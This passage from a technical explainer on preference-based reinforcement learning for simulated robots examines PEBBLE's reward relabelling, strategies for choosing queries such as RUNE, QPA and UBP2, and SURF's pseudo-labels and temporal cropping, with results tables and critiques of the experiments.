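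Relabelling also makes the exploration phase useful for learning the task. The 10,000 transitions from that phase originally have novelty rewards, which don't measure walking. After the first batch of labels, the reward model replaces those rewards with task rewards, and SAC can learn from the transitions like any others.

Ibarz and colleagues had already achieved the same effect in their Atari experiments by computing rewards with the current reward model every time the agent drew a batch from its buffer. Kaufmann and colleagues credit both that paper and PEBBLE with this way of making algorithms that learn a value function work with a changing reward.

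A later experiment gives separate evidence that stale rewards hurt performance. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that starts by filling the buffer with poor behaviour and giving all of it a reward of zero. On Walker, agents performed worse when those zeros stayed throughout training than when the reward model replaced them. The teacher there gave numerical scores instead of comparisons, but the buffer works the same way.

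#### Errors spread as quickly as corrections

Relabelling applies the reward model's current predictions, including its errors, to all of the agent's past experience. Suppose the robot spent 2,000 of its exploration steps sliding on its chest, and after the first batch of labels the reward model mistakenly predicts a reward of 0.6 for sliding. PEBBLE then writes 0.6 into all 2,000 transitions at once. Without relabelling, the error would have entered the buffer only when the robot slid again. A later batch of labels can remove the error just as fast, but after the last query, the final model's errors stay in the buffer for the rest of training.

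How much the stored rewards change between updates depends on the number of labels. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, measured how much the predicted reward of each stored transition varied across updates on Walker and Quadruped. They compared PEBBLE with their extension of it, which also trains the reward network to predict what happens next. With few labels, PEBBLE's rewards varied more than the extension's. With 500 labels or more, the two differed little. So when labels are scarce, relabelled rewards are consistent with each other after each update but can still change a lot at the next one.

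The relabelled rewards are also less reliable for some transitions than others, because the labels cover only a small part of the buffer. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) kept relabelling but drew half of each training batch from the agent's most recent trajectories. Their method also takes its queries from recent behaviour, so the critic trains more often on transitions for which the reward model has fresh labels. Changing only the batches improved PEBBLE slightly on some tasks, and combining this with the change to the queries produced larger gains.

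### Results against Preference PPO

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, which they rebuilt around proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer on-policy algorithm, and called Preference PPO. It learned its reward model in the same way as PEBBLE, with an ensemble of networks, but it did not explore before the first query and could not reuse old experience. A perfect simulated teacher answered the queries for both methods, and each curve showed the mean of ten runs.

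On Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, PEBBLE received 1,400, 700 or 400 labels, and Preference PPO received 2,100 or 1,400. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE reached the same true return as SAC trained directly on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. Each method is best compared with its own base algorithm, because SAC usually learns these tasks faster than PPO, even with the same reward. The learning curves count PEBBLE's 10,000 exploration steps as part of its training.

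Lee and colleagues measured success rates on six Meta-world robot-arm tasks. They used budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 labels for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button. They used 25,000 or 50,000 labels for opening a drawer and sweeping a block into a hole. PEBBLE matched SAC with the true reward on all six tasks and did better than Preference PPO, which received at least as many labels.

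So the number of labels that counts as "few" is quite different for a robot arm than for a walking robot. Part of the difference may come from segment length, since 10 steps contain less behaviour than 50. Lee and colleagues also randomised the positions of the objects and goals in every episode, which made the arm tasks more realistic and presumably harder.

The comparison does not show why PEBBLE did better, because the two methods differed in exploration, learning algorithm and choice of queries. Later the same year, Lee and colleagues ran a fairer test for *B-Pref*, giving both methods an exploration phase (10,000 steps for PEBBLE and 32,000 for Preference PPO) and the same rule for choosing queries. PEBBLE still did better in most of the environments, with the largest gains on the robot-arm tasks. The main remaining difference was that PEBBLE used SAC with relabelling while Preference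 PPO used PPO, so reusing old experience accounts for a substantial part of the advantage.

#### Smaller budgets

PEBBLE matched SAC with 1,400 labels, but that result doesn't show how quickly it gets worse with fewer. Metcalf and colleagues reran PEBBLE with budgets down to 50 labels, using the public B-Pref code, a perfect simulated teacher and ten runs per result. They calculated normalised return differently from usual, dividing PEBBLE's true return by SAC's at points throughout training and averaging the ratios, so an agent that learns slowly scores below 1 even if it eventually catches up.

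| Task | Labels | PEBBLE's normalised return | Labels | PEBBLE's normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 500 | 0.74 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 500 | 0.86 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 500 | 0.56 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 10,000 | 0.66 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 10,000 | 0.28 |

On Quadruped, PEBBLE reached 0.86 with 1,000 labels and 0.94 with 2,000, which fits the original result at 1,400. Sweep Into was much harder. PEBBLE reached only 0.53 with 20,000 labels, though Lee and colleagues had used shorter segments and at least 25,000 labels for that task. Results also varied widely between runs. With 50 labels on Quadruped, the mean was 0.38 and the standard deviation was 0.26, so some agents probably learned to walk fairly well while others hardly moved forward.

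The poor results with 50 labels, like any low normalised return, could be due to reward model error, too little guidance or exploitation.

### What each addition contributed

Lee and colleagues separated the effects of exploration and relabelling by training agents on Quadruped with 1,400 labels and adding one technique at a time. Relabelling improved the true return considerably. Adding exploration made learning faster still and raised the final return. They ran this test on only one task, but they also found that adding exploration to Preference PPO helped on Quadruped and Walker.

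Lee and colleagues attributed the benefit of exploration to varied clips, which they said can lead the teacher to induce a "better-shaped reward". But they measured only the true return of the trained agents and never compared the reward models learned with and without exploration. Exploration could have raised the true return without improving the reward model, because it leaves the robot already able to move its legs with some coordination. It also adds states to the buffer that random actions would never have reached, and the critic can learn from these.

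The result with Preference PPO rules out part of this alternative explanation. PPO can't keep learning from the exploration data, so the varied buffer can't have helped its critic later. But its policy still started from a better point and its first queries still showed more varied clips, either of which could explain the improvement.

Lee and colleagues expected random behaviour to produce clips that are uninformative and difficult for people to judge. The experiments also leave the second half of this argument untested, because no pair is difficult for a simulated teacher. Exploration might therefore help more with a human teacher than these experiments suggest.

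To settle the question, one could take the finished reward models from agents that explored and agents that did not, and either compare their accuracy on the same new pairs of clips or train a fresh agent on each. Metcalf and colleagues trained fresh SAC agents on frozen PEBBLE rewards. On Walker the new agents usually did slightly worse than the original ones, and on Quadruped they did worse, equally well or better, depending on the budget. But all of those reward models came from runs with an exploration phase, so the experiment can't show whether exploring improved them.

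The evidence for relabelling is easier to interpret because relabelling doesn't change the teacher's answers or how the reward model learns from them, at least until the agent behaves differently and produces different clips. If the true return rises, the most likely reason is that the critic has stopped learning from outdated rewards, as the theory predicts.

### Behaviours taught by people

In a smaller set of experiments, Lee and colleagues answered the queries themselves, watching one-second clips and spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They used 50 queries to teach a cart to swing a pole, 50 to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, and 200 to teach Quadruped to wave a front leg. The benchmark has no reward function for any of these behaviours. They could also teach variations, such as waving a different leg or spinning in the opposite direction.

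Fifty queries would take up to about four minutes at the 3 to 5 seconds per query that contractors took in 2017. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 queries to teach a backflip, so PEBBLE seems to have needed far fewer. The comparison is loose because nobody could measure how good either backflip was without a true reward, and the evidence for PEBBLE consists of videos and still frames. Lee and colleagues did not report how often such training failed. The teachers had also designed the method, so they presumably knew which differences between clips the reward model needed to learn, and a newcomer might need more queries.

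These demonstrations show that people can teach an agent a behaviour by comparing clips, starting with only an idea of what they want. The benchmark results can't show this, because a simulated teacher relies on a reward function that somebody has already written, and the agent is supposed to do without one. The researchers also used 200 queries to correct a Walker agent that had exploited the benchmark's own reward by walking on one leg.

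### PEBBLE as a base for later methods

Most of the later methods for training robots with few labels keep PEBBLE's structure and change one part of it. *SURF* (2022) uses PEBBLE's settings, including the three networks and the 10,000 steps of exploration, but changes how the reward model learns. RUNE, by Liang and colleagues, continues to reward exploration after the first queries, with a bonus for states on which the reward networks disagree. The extension by Metcalf and colleagues and the changed queries of Hu and colleagues also build on PEBBLE. An overview in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) starts with PEBBLE and goes on to newer methods that filter out wrong labels or make better use of ties.

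The basic design is still used when the teacher is a large pretrained model rather than a person or a program that reads the true reward. *PRIMT* (2025) gets its feedback from such models and uses PEBBLE as the basis for every method it compares, with segments of 100 steps and up to 20,000 labels. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) takes its preferences from a language model and trains the agent with a different off-policy algorithm. It keeps relabelling but replaces exploration for novelty with brief training on an arbitrary stand-in reward, which produces the clips for the first queries.

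Because so many methods build on PEBBLE, their published gains are mostly improvements over PEBBLE on the tasks Lee and colleagues tuned it for. Many also share the B-Pref code, and Hu and colleagues needed to change only about 20 lines of an existing method. This makes the methods easier to compare, but a weakness in their common design, such as choosing queries from the entire replay buffer, can affect all of them.

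## Choosing which clips to ask about

After 200 episodes on Walker, PEBBLE's replay buffer holds 200,000 steps. They contain about 190,000 50-step clips, which make about 18 billion possible pairs. A budget of 1,400 queries covers almost none of them. Researchers have tried to use the budget better by searching the stored clips for the most useful pairs, and by sending the agent to places where new clips would be more useful.

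### The ideal query

The best query is the one whose answer most improves the final agent. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues call this improvement the expected value of information. To compute it for one pair, a researcher would assume the teacher prefers the first clip, retrain the reward model with that label, train an agent on the new reward and measure how well it behaves. The researcher would then do the same for the opposite answer and average the two results, weighted by how likely each answer is. Scoring 1,000 candidate pairs this way would take 2,000 full training runs to choose a single query. Even then, the agent's true return would be unknown, because the only measure available during training is the reward model that the query is supposed to correct.

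Lee and colleagues therefore followed earlier work and looked for queries likely to change the reward model. Estimating that change takes much less computation, but a label can change the reward model a lot without improving the agent.

### Substitutes for the ideal query

Uniform sampling picks pairs at random from the buffer. The other methods Lee and colleagues tested for *B-Pref* start with a larger random batch of candidate pairs and keep only some of them.

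Disagreement sampling uses the ensemble of reward networks. Each network $i$ predicts a probability $p_i$ that the teacher will prefer the first clip, and the method keeps the pairs for which these predictions have the highest variance. Entropy sampling needs only one predicted probability $p$ and keeps the pairs with the highest

$$\mathcal{H}(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

This entropy has its maximum of 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, so the method favours pairs whose predicted total rewards are almost equal.

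Disagreement and entropy can select different pairs. In this invented example, three networks predict the teacher's answer for three pairs of clips of a walking robot. The entropy is calculated from their average prediction.

| Pair | Predictions that the first clip is better | Average | Entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two almost identical steps | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.0001 |
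| Sliding and shuffling | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.0617 |
| Walking and falling | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |

Entropy sampling picks the two almost identical steps. If the teacher calls them equally good, the label barely changes the networks, because they already predict an even chance. Disagreement sampling picks the slide and the shuffle. The networks make different predictions about that pair, so any answer will correct at least one of them. Neither method would ask about walking and falling, which is sensible as long as the networks are right.

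The three reward networks may all be wrong in the same way. If all three wrongly gave sliding a 98% chance of beating walking, both the entropy and the variance of their predictions would be low, so a method that selects pairs by either measure would skip this pair. The networks start from different random weights but learn from the same labels, so they can easily share a mistake about behaviour that no label covers. An agent is also most likely to exploit this kind of mistake, because averaging the networks doesn't correct it.

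Coverage sampling is designed to pick queries that differ from each other, without using the reward model. It joins the states in both clips into one list of numbers and measures the straight-line distance between lists. It then chooses pairs one at a time to keep every candidate close to a chosen pair. Hybrid sampling first keeps the most uncertain candidates, measured by disagreement or entropy, and then picks a varied selection from among them. In principle, this prevents a batch from containing 50 versions of the same uncertain pair.

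### How much the choice of pairs mattered

The benefit of choosing queries by uncertainty depended on the task. In the *PEBBLE* experiments, Lee and colleagues gave each agent 1,400 labels on the walking and running tasks. Disagreement and entropy sampling both beat uniform sampling on Quadruped, but not on Walker or Cheetah. On the robot-arm tasks, the sampling method made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window, but the uncertainty-based methods generally did better on the harder tasks. Ibarz and colleagues had earlier seen little benefit from choosing queries by uncertainty in their Atari experiments.

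One reason may be that 1,400 labels are plenty for Walker and Cheetah. PEBBLE already matched SAC with the true reward at that budget, so choosing better queries could improve little. The experiment can't show whether the choice would matter with 100 labels.

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tested the full set of methods on Quadruped, with ten runs each and budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries. Disagreement and entropy sampling again gave the highest returns. Coverage sampling did no better than picking pairs at random and took longer to compute.

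The way coverage sampling measures distance may explain its poor result. Quadruped's state has 58 numbers, so a pair of 50-step clips is described by 5,800. Two clips of the same walk, one starting half a stride later, can be far apart by this measure even though a teacher would see no difference. The method may therefore use queries on differences in timing or joint speed that don't matter for the task.

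Uncertain queries also drew more "equally good" answers from a simulated teacher that calls two clips equal when their total rewards are similar. Uniform and coverage sampling got more labels with a clear winner, yet led to lower returns. Lee and colleagues expected uncertain queries to give the reward model more information even when the answer is a tie. This is plausible for pairs like the slide and the shuffle, where a tie would pull the predictions of 0.95 and 0.90 down towards 0.5.

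However, the high returns could also have caused the ties. The teacher called two clips equally good if their total rewards differed by less than 10% of the current agent's average reward per clip. This threshold rose as the agent improved, so a better agent would tend to receive more ties regardless of which clips it asked about. The experiment shows that ties did not prevent high returns, but not that they contributed to them.

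### When to ask

PEBBLE makes the same number of queries in every batch, whereas Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues had made more at the start and fewer later. Early labels affect more of the agent's training, but later labels cover more competent behaviour, which the reward model has to rank correctly if the agent is to keep improving.

Lee and colleagues compared three schedules with the same total budget and a perfect simulated teacher. One used equal batches, a decreasing schedule started with a batch twice that size, and an increasing schedule started with a batch half that size. With a budget of 2,000 queries in ten batches, for example, the first batch would contain 200, 400 or 100 queries. Neither the decreasing nor the increasing schedule gave a big gain over equal batches in most of the environments. Lee and colleagues suggested that a schedule that adapts to the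 agent's progress might do better than a fixed rule.

### RUNE: exploring where the reward networks disagree

Every sampling method can choose only from clips the agent has already produced. If a robot arm has never touched the door handle, no choice of pairs can teach the reward model about turning it. PEBBLE's exploration phase helps with this at the start, but ends before the first query.

RUNE, the method of Liang and colleagues, keeps the agent exploring while the teacher answers queries. It uses the same disagreement between networks as disagreement sampling, but as a reward. The agent trains on

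$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t, a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

where $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ is the average of the networks' predicted rewards, $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ is their standard deviation, and $\beta_t$ sets the weight of the bonus at training step $t$. The weight starts at 0.05 and shrinks at a rate $\rho$ of 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001, so it halves about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps. After each update of the reward networks, RUNE recomputes the bonus for every stored transition along with the predicted reward.

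RUNE's bonus is small. Suppose the three networks score a movement at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.5 and the initial bonus is only about 0.02, so the agent prefers this movement to one that all the networks score at 0.5, but not to one that they all score at 0.6. RUNE therefore explores mainly among behaviours that the reward model already scores about equally.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE and tested the combination on six Meta-World tasks, with a perfect simulated teacher and five runs per result. The table gives the final success rates, with standard deviations, at the smaller of the two budgets they reported for each task.

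| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |

Five runs are too few to measure differences of this size between RUNE and PEBBLE. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce a mean of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.40, so the whole improvement on Door Close probably comes from one run. Liang and colleagues also tried several settings for RUNE and reported the best, while PEBBLE kept its original ones. Even so, RUNE had the higher mean on all six tasks. It also improved Preference PPO on Button Press, from 0.46 to 0.64 with 20,000 labels and from 0.35 to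 0.51 with 10,000.

They also compared RUNE with three bonuses that don't involve the reward model. These rewarded the agent for visiting unusual states, states that a network predicted poorly, or states for which the predictions of several such networks differed. All three helped PEBBLE learn faster on various tasks, but RUNE helped most. So part of RUNE's benefit seems to come from continued exploration of any kind, and part from using the reward networks to direct it.

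In the RUNE experiments, Liang and colleagues measured reward model error directly, which few studies in this field have done. They plotted the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards on Door Open and other arm tasks. This distance is a correlation-based measure of how much two reward functions differ. RUNE's rewards approached the true reward sooner than PEBBLE's and ended up closer to it. Liang and colleagues published these distances only as curves. They measured them on random movements, so the distances can't show whether RUNE reduced the errors that a trained agent would exploit.

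### Queries that don't concern the current policy

RUNE and uncertainty sampling both try to reduce uncertainty in the reward model. Hu and colleagues argued that this can be the wrong aim, because the most uncertain clips often show behaviour that the agent no longer produces. They called this problem query-policy misalignment. For example, a robot that can stand and is now trying to take a step gains little from a label comparing two ways of falling over. The label may make the reward model more accurate overall, but not on the behaviour the robot needs to improve next.

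Hu and colleagues first demonstrated the value of querying recent clips in a small simulation, where an agent moves across a square from one corner to another in steps of limited size. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. The teacher answered only eight queries, one at a time, about clips of five steps. Uniform and disagreement sampling mostly picked clips from parts of the square that the current policy no longer visited. When the researchers restricted the queries to recent clips, the agent learned much faster. The learned reward penalised detours more strictly than the true reward, which made it a better guide to the goal.

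They then checked for misalignment on Walker and Cheetah by calculating how likely the current policy was to take the actions in each queried clip. This likelihood was low for PEBBLE's queries.

#### The remedy

Query-policy alignment (QPA) draws its queries at random from the agent's most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It doesn't measure disagreement between reward networks, so it needs only one. Half of each training batch also comes from these recent trajectories.

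The B-Pref code already kept a separate buffer for choosing queries, so Hu and colleagues only had to shrink it. They set its size to 100 episodes for PEBBLE and 10 for QPA on most tasks. On Walker, the last batch of queries comes after about 200 episodes, so even PEBBLE was then choosing from roughly the latest half of the agent's experience. The result therefore suggests that clips can lose much of their value within 100 episodes.

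Hu and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for concentrating on current behaviour. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy visits, and $\alpha$ the critic's average error there in estimating returns under the learned reward. Then the critic's average error about the true return is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the estimated return. Errors in places the policy never visits don't appear in the formula.

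This argument covers how accurately the critic rates the agent's current behaviour. But a policy improves by shifting towards actions it has rarely taken, and the critic must rate those too. The formula does not detect when the reward model overrates one of them. QPA relies on correcting such errors once the agent has begun to exploit them and the new behaviour appears in its recent clips. This works while queries remain, but after the last one the reward model gets no more corrections, and it has had few labels on behaviour outside the agent's recent path.

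#### Results

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE using a perfect simulated teacher and five runs per task. PEBBLE chose its queries by disagreement. The table gives the average true return at the end of training.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | SAC with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
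| Cheetah, running | 60 | 301 | 529 | 812 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

On Walker with 100 labels, the normalised return rose from 0.41 to 0.85. The gains were smaller on three robot-arm tasks, where success rates rose from 74% to 80%, from 58% to 65% and from 80% to 84%. Most of these rates had standard deviations of about 40 percentage points, so the arm results are weak evidence.

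The table overstates the effect of the queries alone, because QPA also trained its reward model on many shorter snippets cut from each labelled pair, and PEBBLE did not. The best evidence for Hu and colleagues' explanation is a separate test on Walker and Cheetah, in which they changed only PEBBLE's queries and the returns still improved considerably.

The size of the gain also depends on how well PEBBLE performs in the comparison. On Quadruped with 1,000 labels, its final normalised return here was 0.53, with a standard deviation of about 0.33 across runs. Metcalf and colleagues reported 0.86 with the same number of labels, even though their figure included the slow start of training. Differences in settings between research groups can therefore matter about as much as the choice of queries.

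Hu and colleagues found that a buffer of the five most recent trajectories was not always better than one of the ten most recent, perhaps because clips from such a small buffer look alike and labels on them carry less information. They also tried drawing 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the whole replay buffer, which includes older clips, in the hope of finding behaviour with high reward, but returns fell.

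In a test with people, two of the researchers answered 100 queries on Cheetah, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The researchers could skip pairs they found hard to judge, and skipped pairs did not count towards the budget.

### Planning with uncertainty

RUNE's agent has to wander into an uncertain state before it learns that a bonus is available there. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, instead let the agent plan a route to such states. Their method trains an ensemble of networks to predict how the environment responds to each action, alongside ensembles for the reward and for long-term value. At every step, the planner imagines many sequences of actions over the next $H$ steps and searches for the sequence with the highest score:

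$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big)$$

Here $\mu^r$ is the predicted reward and $\mu^q$ is the predicted return beyond the planned steps. The terms $\sigma^r$, $\sigma^d$ and $\sigma^q$ measure uncertainty about the reward, the environment's response and the later return. The weights $\lambda$ adjust automatically during training. The agent takes only the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

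UBP2 also chooses its queries optimistically. It ranks pairs from the whole replay buffer and prefers those with high predicted reward and high uncertainty about it. This is close to searching for errors the agent could exploit, since an agent that maximises the learned reward moves towards whatever the model scores highly. Plain disagreement sampling could use the same query to compare two kinds of fall whose exact ranking will never matter.

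Choosing clips from the whole buffer goes against the advice of Hu and colleagues. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because preferring clips with high predicted reward already excludes most of the old, clumsy behaviour that made PEBBLE's queries wasteful.

Once the query budget runs out, UBP2 stops planning with uncertainty and switches to a policy trained on the learned reward. This is sensible because visiting an uncertain state can lead to a label that corrects the model only while the teacher is still answering. After that, the same optimism would only draw the agent towards states where the model may be wrong.

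Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on Meta-World tasks with a simulated teacher. They report that it succeeded earlier on most tasks than methods without a learned model of the environment, and earlier than planning without the uncertainty terms. Its advantage over the best earlier methods held on average, but not on every task. This advantage is a reduction in the experience the agent needed, which is different from a reduction in the number of labels.

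They also prove that the agent's average shortfall per episode from the best policy shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. The proof assumes that the reward and environment functions are smooth and that the models' uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. Ensembles of neural networks don't guarantee good calibration. When all the networks make the same mistake, their estimated uncertainty about that prediction is too low.

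### Asking about several agents

A single agent can also settle on one way of doing a task before the teacher has seen any alternative. If a robot learns early to shuffle, its recent clips all show shuffling, and the reward model learns from the labels to tell good shuffles from bad ones. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026) found in *PB²* that existing methods can get stuck in such local optima and then need excessive feedback.

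Driss and colleagues train a diverse population of agents and draw queries from the behaviour of all of them, so the reward model learns from a wider range of behaviour and the teacher compares clips that are easier to tell apart. They report that this explored the possible preferences more effectively in environments with complex rewards. They also found it considerably more robust than single-agent methods when the teacher made mistakes on similar clips.

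A population of agents could also solve a problem that QPA leaves open, which is that recent clips from one agent are relevant but often nearly identical. Recent clips from several different agents can be both relevant and varied. Training several agents at once requires more computation and simulated experience, though. This is reasonable when a person supplies the labels and simulation takes little compute, but much harder to justify on a physical robot.

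## SURF and related methods: training the reward model on more than the labels

The teacher labels very little of what the agent does, however well a method chooses its queries. On Walker, 100 queries, each comparing two 50-step clips, cover at most 10,000 of the 200,000 transitions that 200 episodes produce, and PEBBLE's reward model learns only from the transitions in those clips.

*SURF*, which Jongjin Park and colleagues published in 2022, adds two techniques to PEBBLE. Pseudo-labelling, which comes from image recognition, also trains the reward model on pairs of clips that no teacher has compared, using the model's own predictions as labels. Temporal cropping cuts shorter clips out of each pair, so one answer from the teacher gives many training examples.

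### Pseudo-labels

After each batch of queries, SURF draws unlabelled pairs of clips at random from the replay buffer. It draws 10 for every labelled pair if the total budget is at least 1,000 queries, and 100 if the budget is smaller. With a budget of 100 queries in batches of 10, SURF draws 1,000 unlabelled pairs after each batch.

The reward model predicts the teacher's answer for each of these pairs, and the more likely answer becomes the pseudo-label:

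$$\hat y = \begin{cases} (1,0) & \text{if } P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] > 0.5 \\ (0,1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Many such predictions are little better than guesses, so SURF trains only on pairs for which the model gives the more likely answer a probability above a threshold $\tau$. Park and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.999 for Cheetah and for two robot-arm tasks, Window Open and Sweep Into, and to 0.99 for all other tasks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability depends only on the gap $\Delta$ between the two total rewards:

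$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} > \tau \quad\text{when}\quad \Delta > \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

A threshold of 0.99 requires a gap of about 4.6, and 0.999 requires about 6.9. The learned reward can take any value from −1 to 1 at each step, so over a 60-step clip an average difference of only 0.08 per step passes the 0.99 threshold.

The reward model then trains on labelled pairs (marked $l$) and unlabelled pairs (marked $u$) together:

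$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(\sigma_l^0, \sigma_l^1, y) + \lambda\,\ell(\sigma_u^0, \sigma_u^1, \hat y)\,\mathbb{1}(P > \tau)\,\big]$$

$\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for one pair, and the last factor is 1 for pairs that pass the threshold and 0 for the rest. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the main experiments. Each training step uses four times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones, because many unlabelled pairs fail the threshold. SURF recomputes the pseudo-labels at every step, so they change with the model.

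A single pseudo-label has little effect. The slope of the loss measures how strongly a label pushes the two clips' totals apart. It is only 0.01 for a pseudo-label that the model already predicts with probability 0.99, compared with 0.5 for a teacher's label on a pair the model is undecided about. Pseudo-labels can therefore matter only because there are so many of them, or because cropping changes the clips after the model has labelled them.

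### Confident mistakes

Training on a pseudo-label makes the reward model more certain of what it already predicts, but adds no information about the teacher's preferences. The added certainty helps if the prediction is right. The threshold doesn't guarantee that it is, because it tests the model's confidence, not its accuracy.

Suppose the reward model gives a walking clip a total of 24 and a clip of the robot sliding on its chest a total of 30. The gap of 6 corresponds to a probability of 0.9975, so with a threshold of 0.99 SURF would train the model to prefer the slide. This training widens the gap, and once the gap exceeds 6.9 the pair would also pass the stricter threshold of 0.999.

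The teacher could easily correct this mistake, because a label in favour of walking would push the totals in the right direction about 400 times as strongly as the pseudo-label pushes them in the wrong one. But SURF chooses its queries by disagreement sampling, so if all three reward networks overrate sliding, it will probably never query the teacher about that pair.

Park and colleagues reported only the agents' true returns and success rates. They did not report what share of the pseudo-labels was correct, although they could have checked every one against their simulated teacher, so their results don't show whether pseudo-labelling made the reward model more accurate.

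### Temporal cropping

Temporal cropping assumes that a teacher who prefers one clip to another would still prefer it if both were slightly shorter or started slightly later. SURF starts with pairs of 60-step clips. For each pair, it picks a random length from 45 to 55 steps, cuts a piece of that length from a random position in each clip, and keeps the original label. The two pieces must be the same length because the Bradley–Terry model compares total rewards. One labelled pair can produce 1,441 different cropped pairs, though they overlap heavily.

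The assumption fails when the reward is concentrated in a few steps. Suppose clip A has a reward of 0 for 45 steps and then 1 in each of its last 5, while clip B has a reward of 0.05 in each of its 50 steps. The totals are 5 and 2.5, so a perfect teacher prefers A. If we crop both clips to 45 steps, B's total is 2.25, but A's is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, depending on where the crop begins. Three of these six crops total less than 2.25, so the label is wrong for half of the cropped pairs.

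SURF's own settings would make this example worse. With 60-step clips and random crops of 45 to 55 steps, about 70% of the cropped pairs would have the wrong label. But cropping removes at most 15 steps from each clip, so if the true reward is between 0 and 1 per step, it can't reverse a label when the clips' total rewards differ by more than 15.

The walking and running tasks suit this technique, because a robot that moves steadily earns a similar reward at every step. A task that gives reward only at the moment of success would be a much harder test.

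### How SURF performed

Park and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE on six Meta-World robot-arm tasks and three walking and running tasks (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped), with five runs per result and a perfect simulated teacher. SURF did better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels on every robot-arm task, and on four of the six it matched SAC trained on the true reward. On Window Open, SURF matched SAC with 400 queries, while PEBBLE remained far behind. SURF also clearly improved returns on the walking and running tasks, with budgets of 100 or 1,000 queries.

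On Walker, SURF outperformed PEBBLE with 50, 100, 200 and 400 queries, and the gain was largest at 50 and 100. We would expect this if the extra training examples make up for missing labels, since PEBBLE has less room to improve when labels are plentiful.

They also added the two techniques to PEBBLE separately and together on Walker with 100 queries. Pseudo-labelling alone improved performance considerably. Cropping helped both with and without pseudo-labels, and the combination did best. The same pattern appeared on Window Open with 400 queries and on a hammering task with 10,000.

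Multiplying the states in the clips by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less than cropping, and adding random noise to the states made PEBBLE worse. Combining either method with cropping did no better than cropping alone. The researchers also varied the range of crop lengths from 2 to 20 steps either side of the middle. Every range improved on PEBBLE, but 20 steps did slightly worse than 10, perhaps because heavier cropping makes more labels wrong.

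#### Thresholds and other settings

On Walker with 100 queries, thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 gave similar returns, but 0.95, a common threshold in image recognition, did worse. Park and colleagues suggested that preferences need a higher threshold because there are only two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time. Using seven unlabelled pairs for each labelled one instead of four lowered the return slightly, and they suspected that the model was overfitting to the unlabelled data. The weight $\lambda$ mattered more than the other settings.

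SURF used different thresholds for different tasks. Outside a benchmark, it would be hard to choose a threshold because there is no true return to compare them by.

#### Learning from images

In another experiment, the agents saw images of 84 by 84 pixels instead of the robot's positions and velocities. Both PEBBLE and SURF replaced SAC with DrQ-v2, an algorithm designed for images. With 200 queries on Walker, SURF performed about as well as DrQ-v2 trained on the true reward, and much better than PEBBLE. On Walker and Quadruped, Park and colleagues gave pseudo-labels a tenth of their usual weight and cropped 54-step clips to between 48 and 52 steps, so these agents relied less on pseudo-labels and cropping.

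### Did SURF need six times fewer labels?

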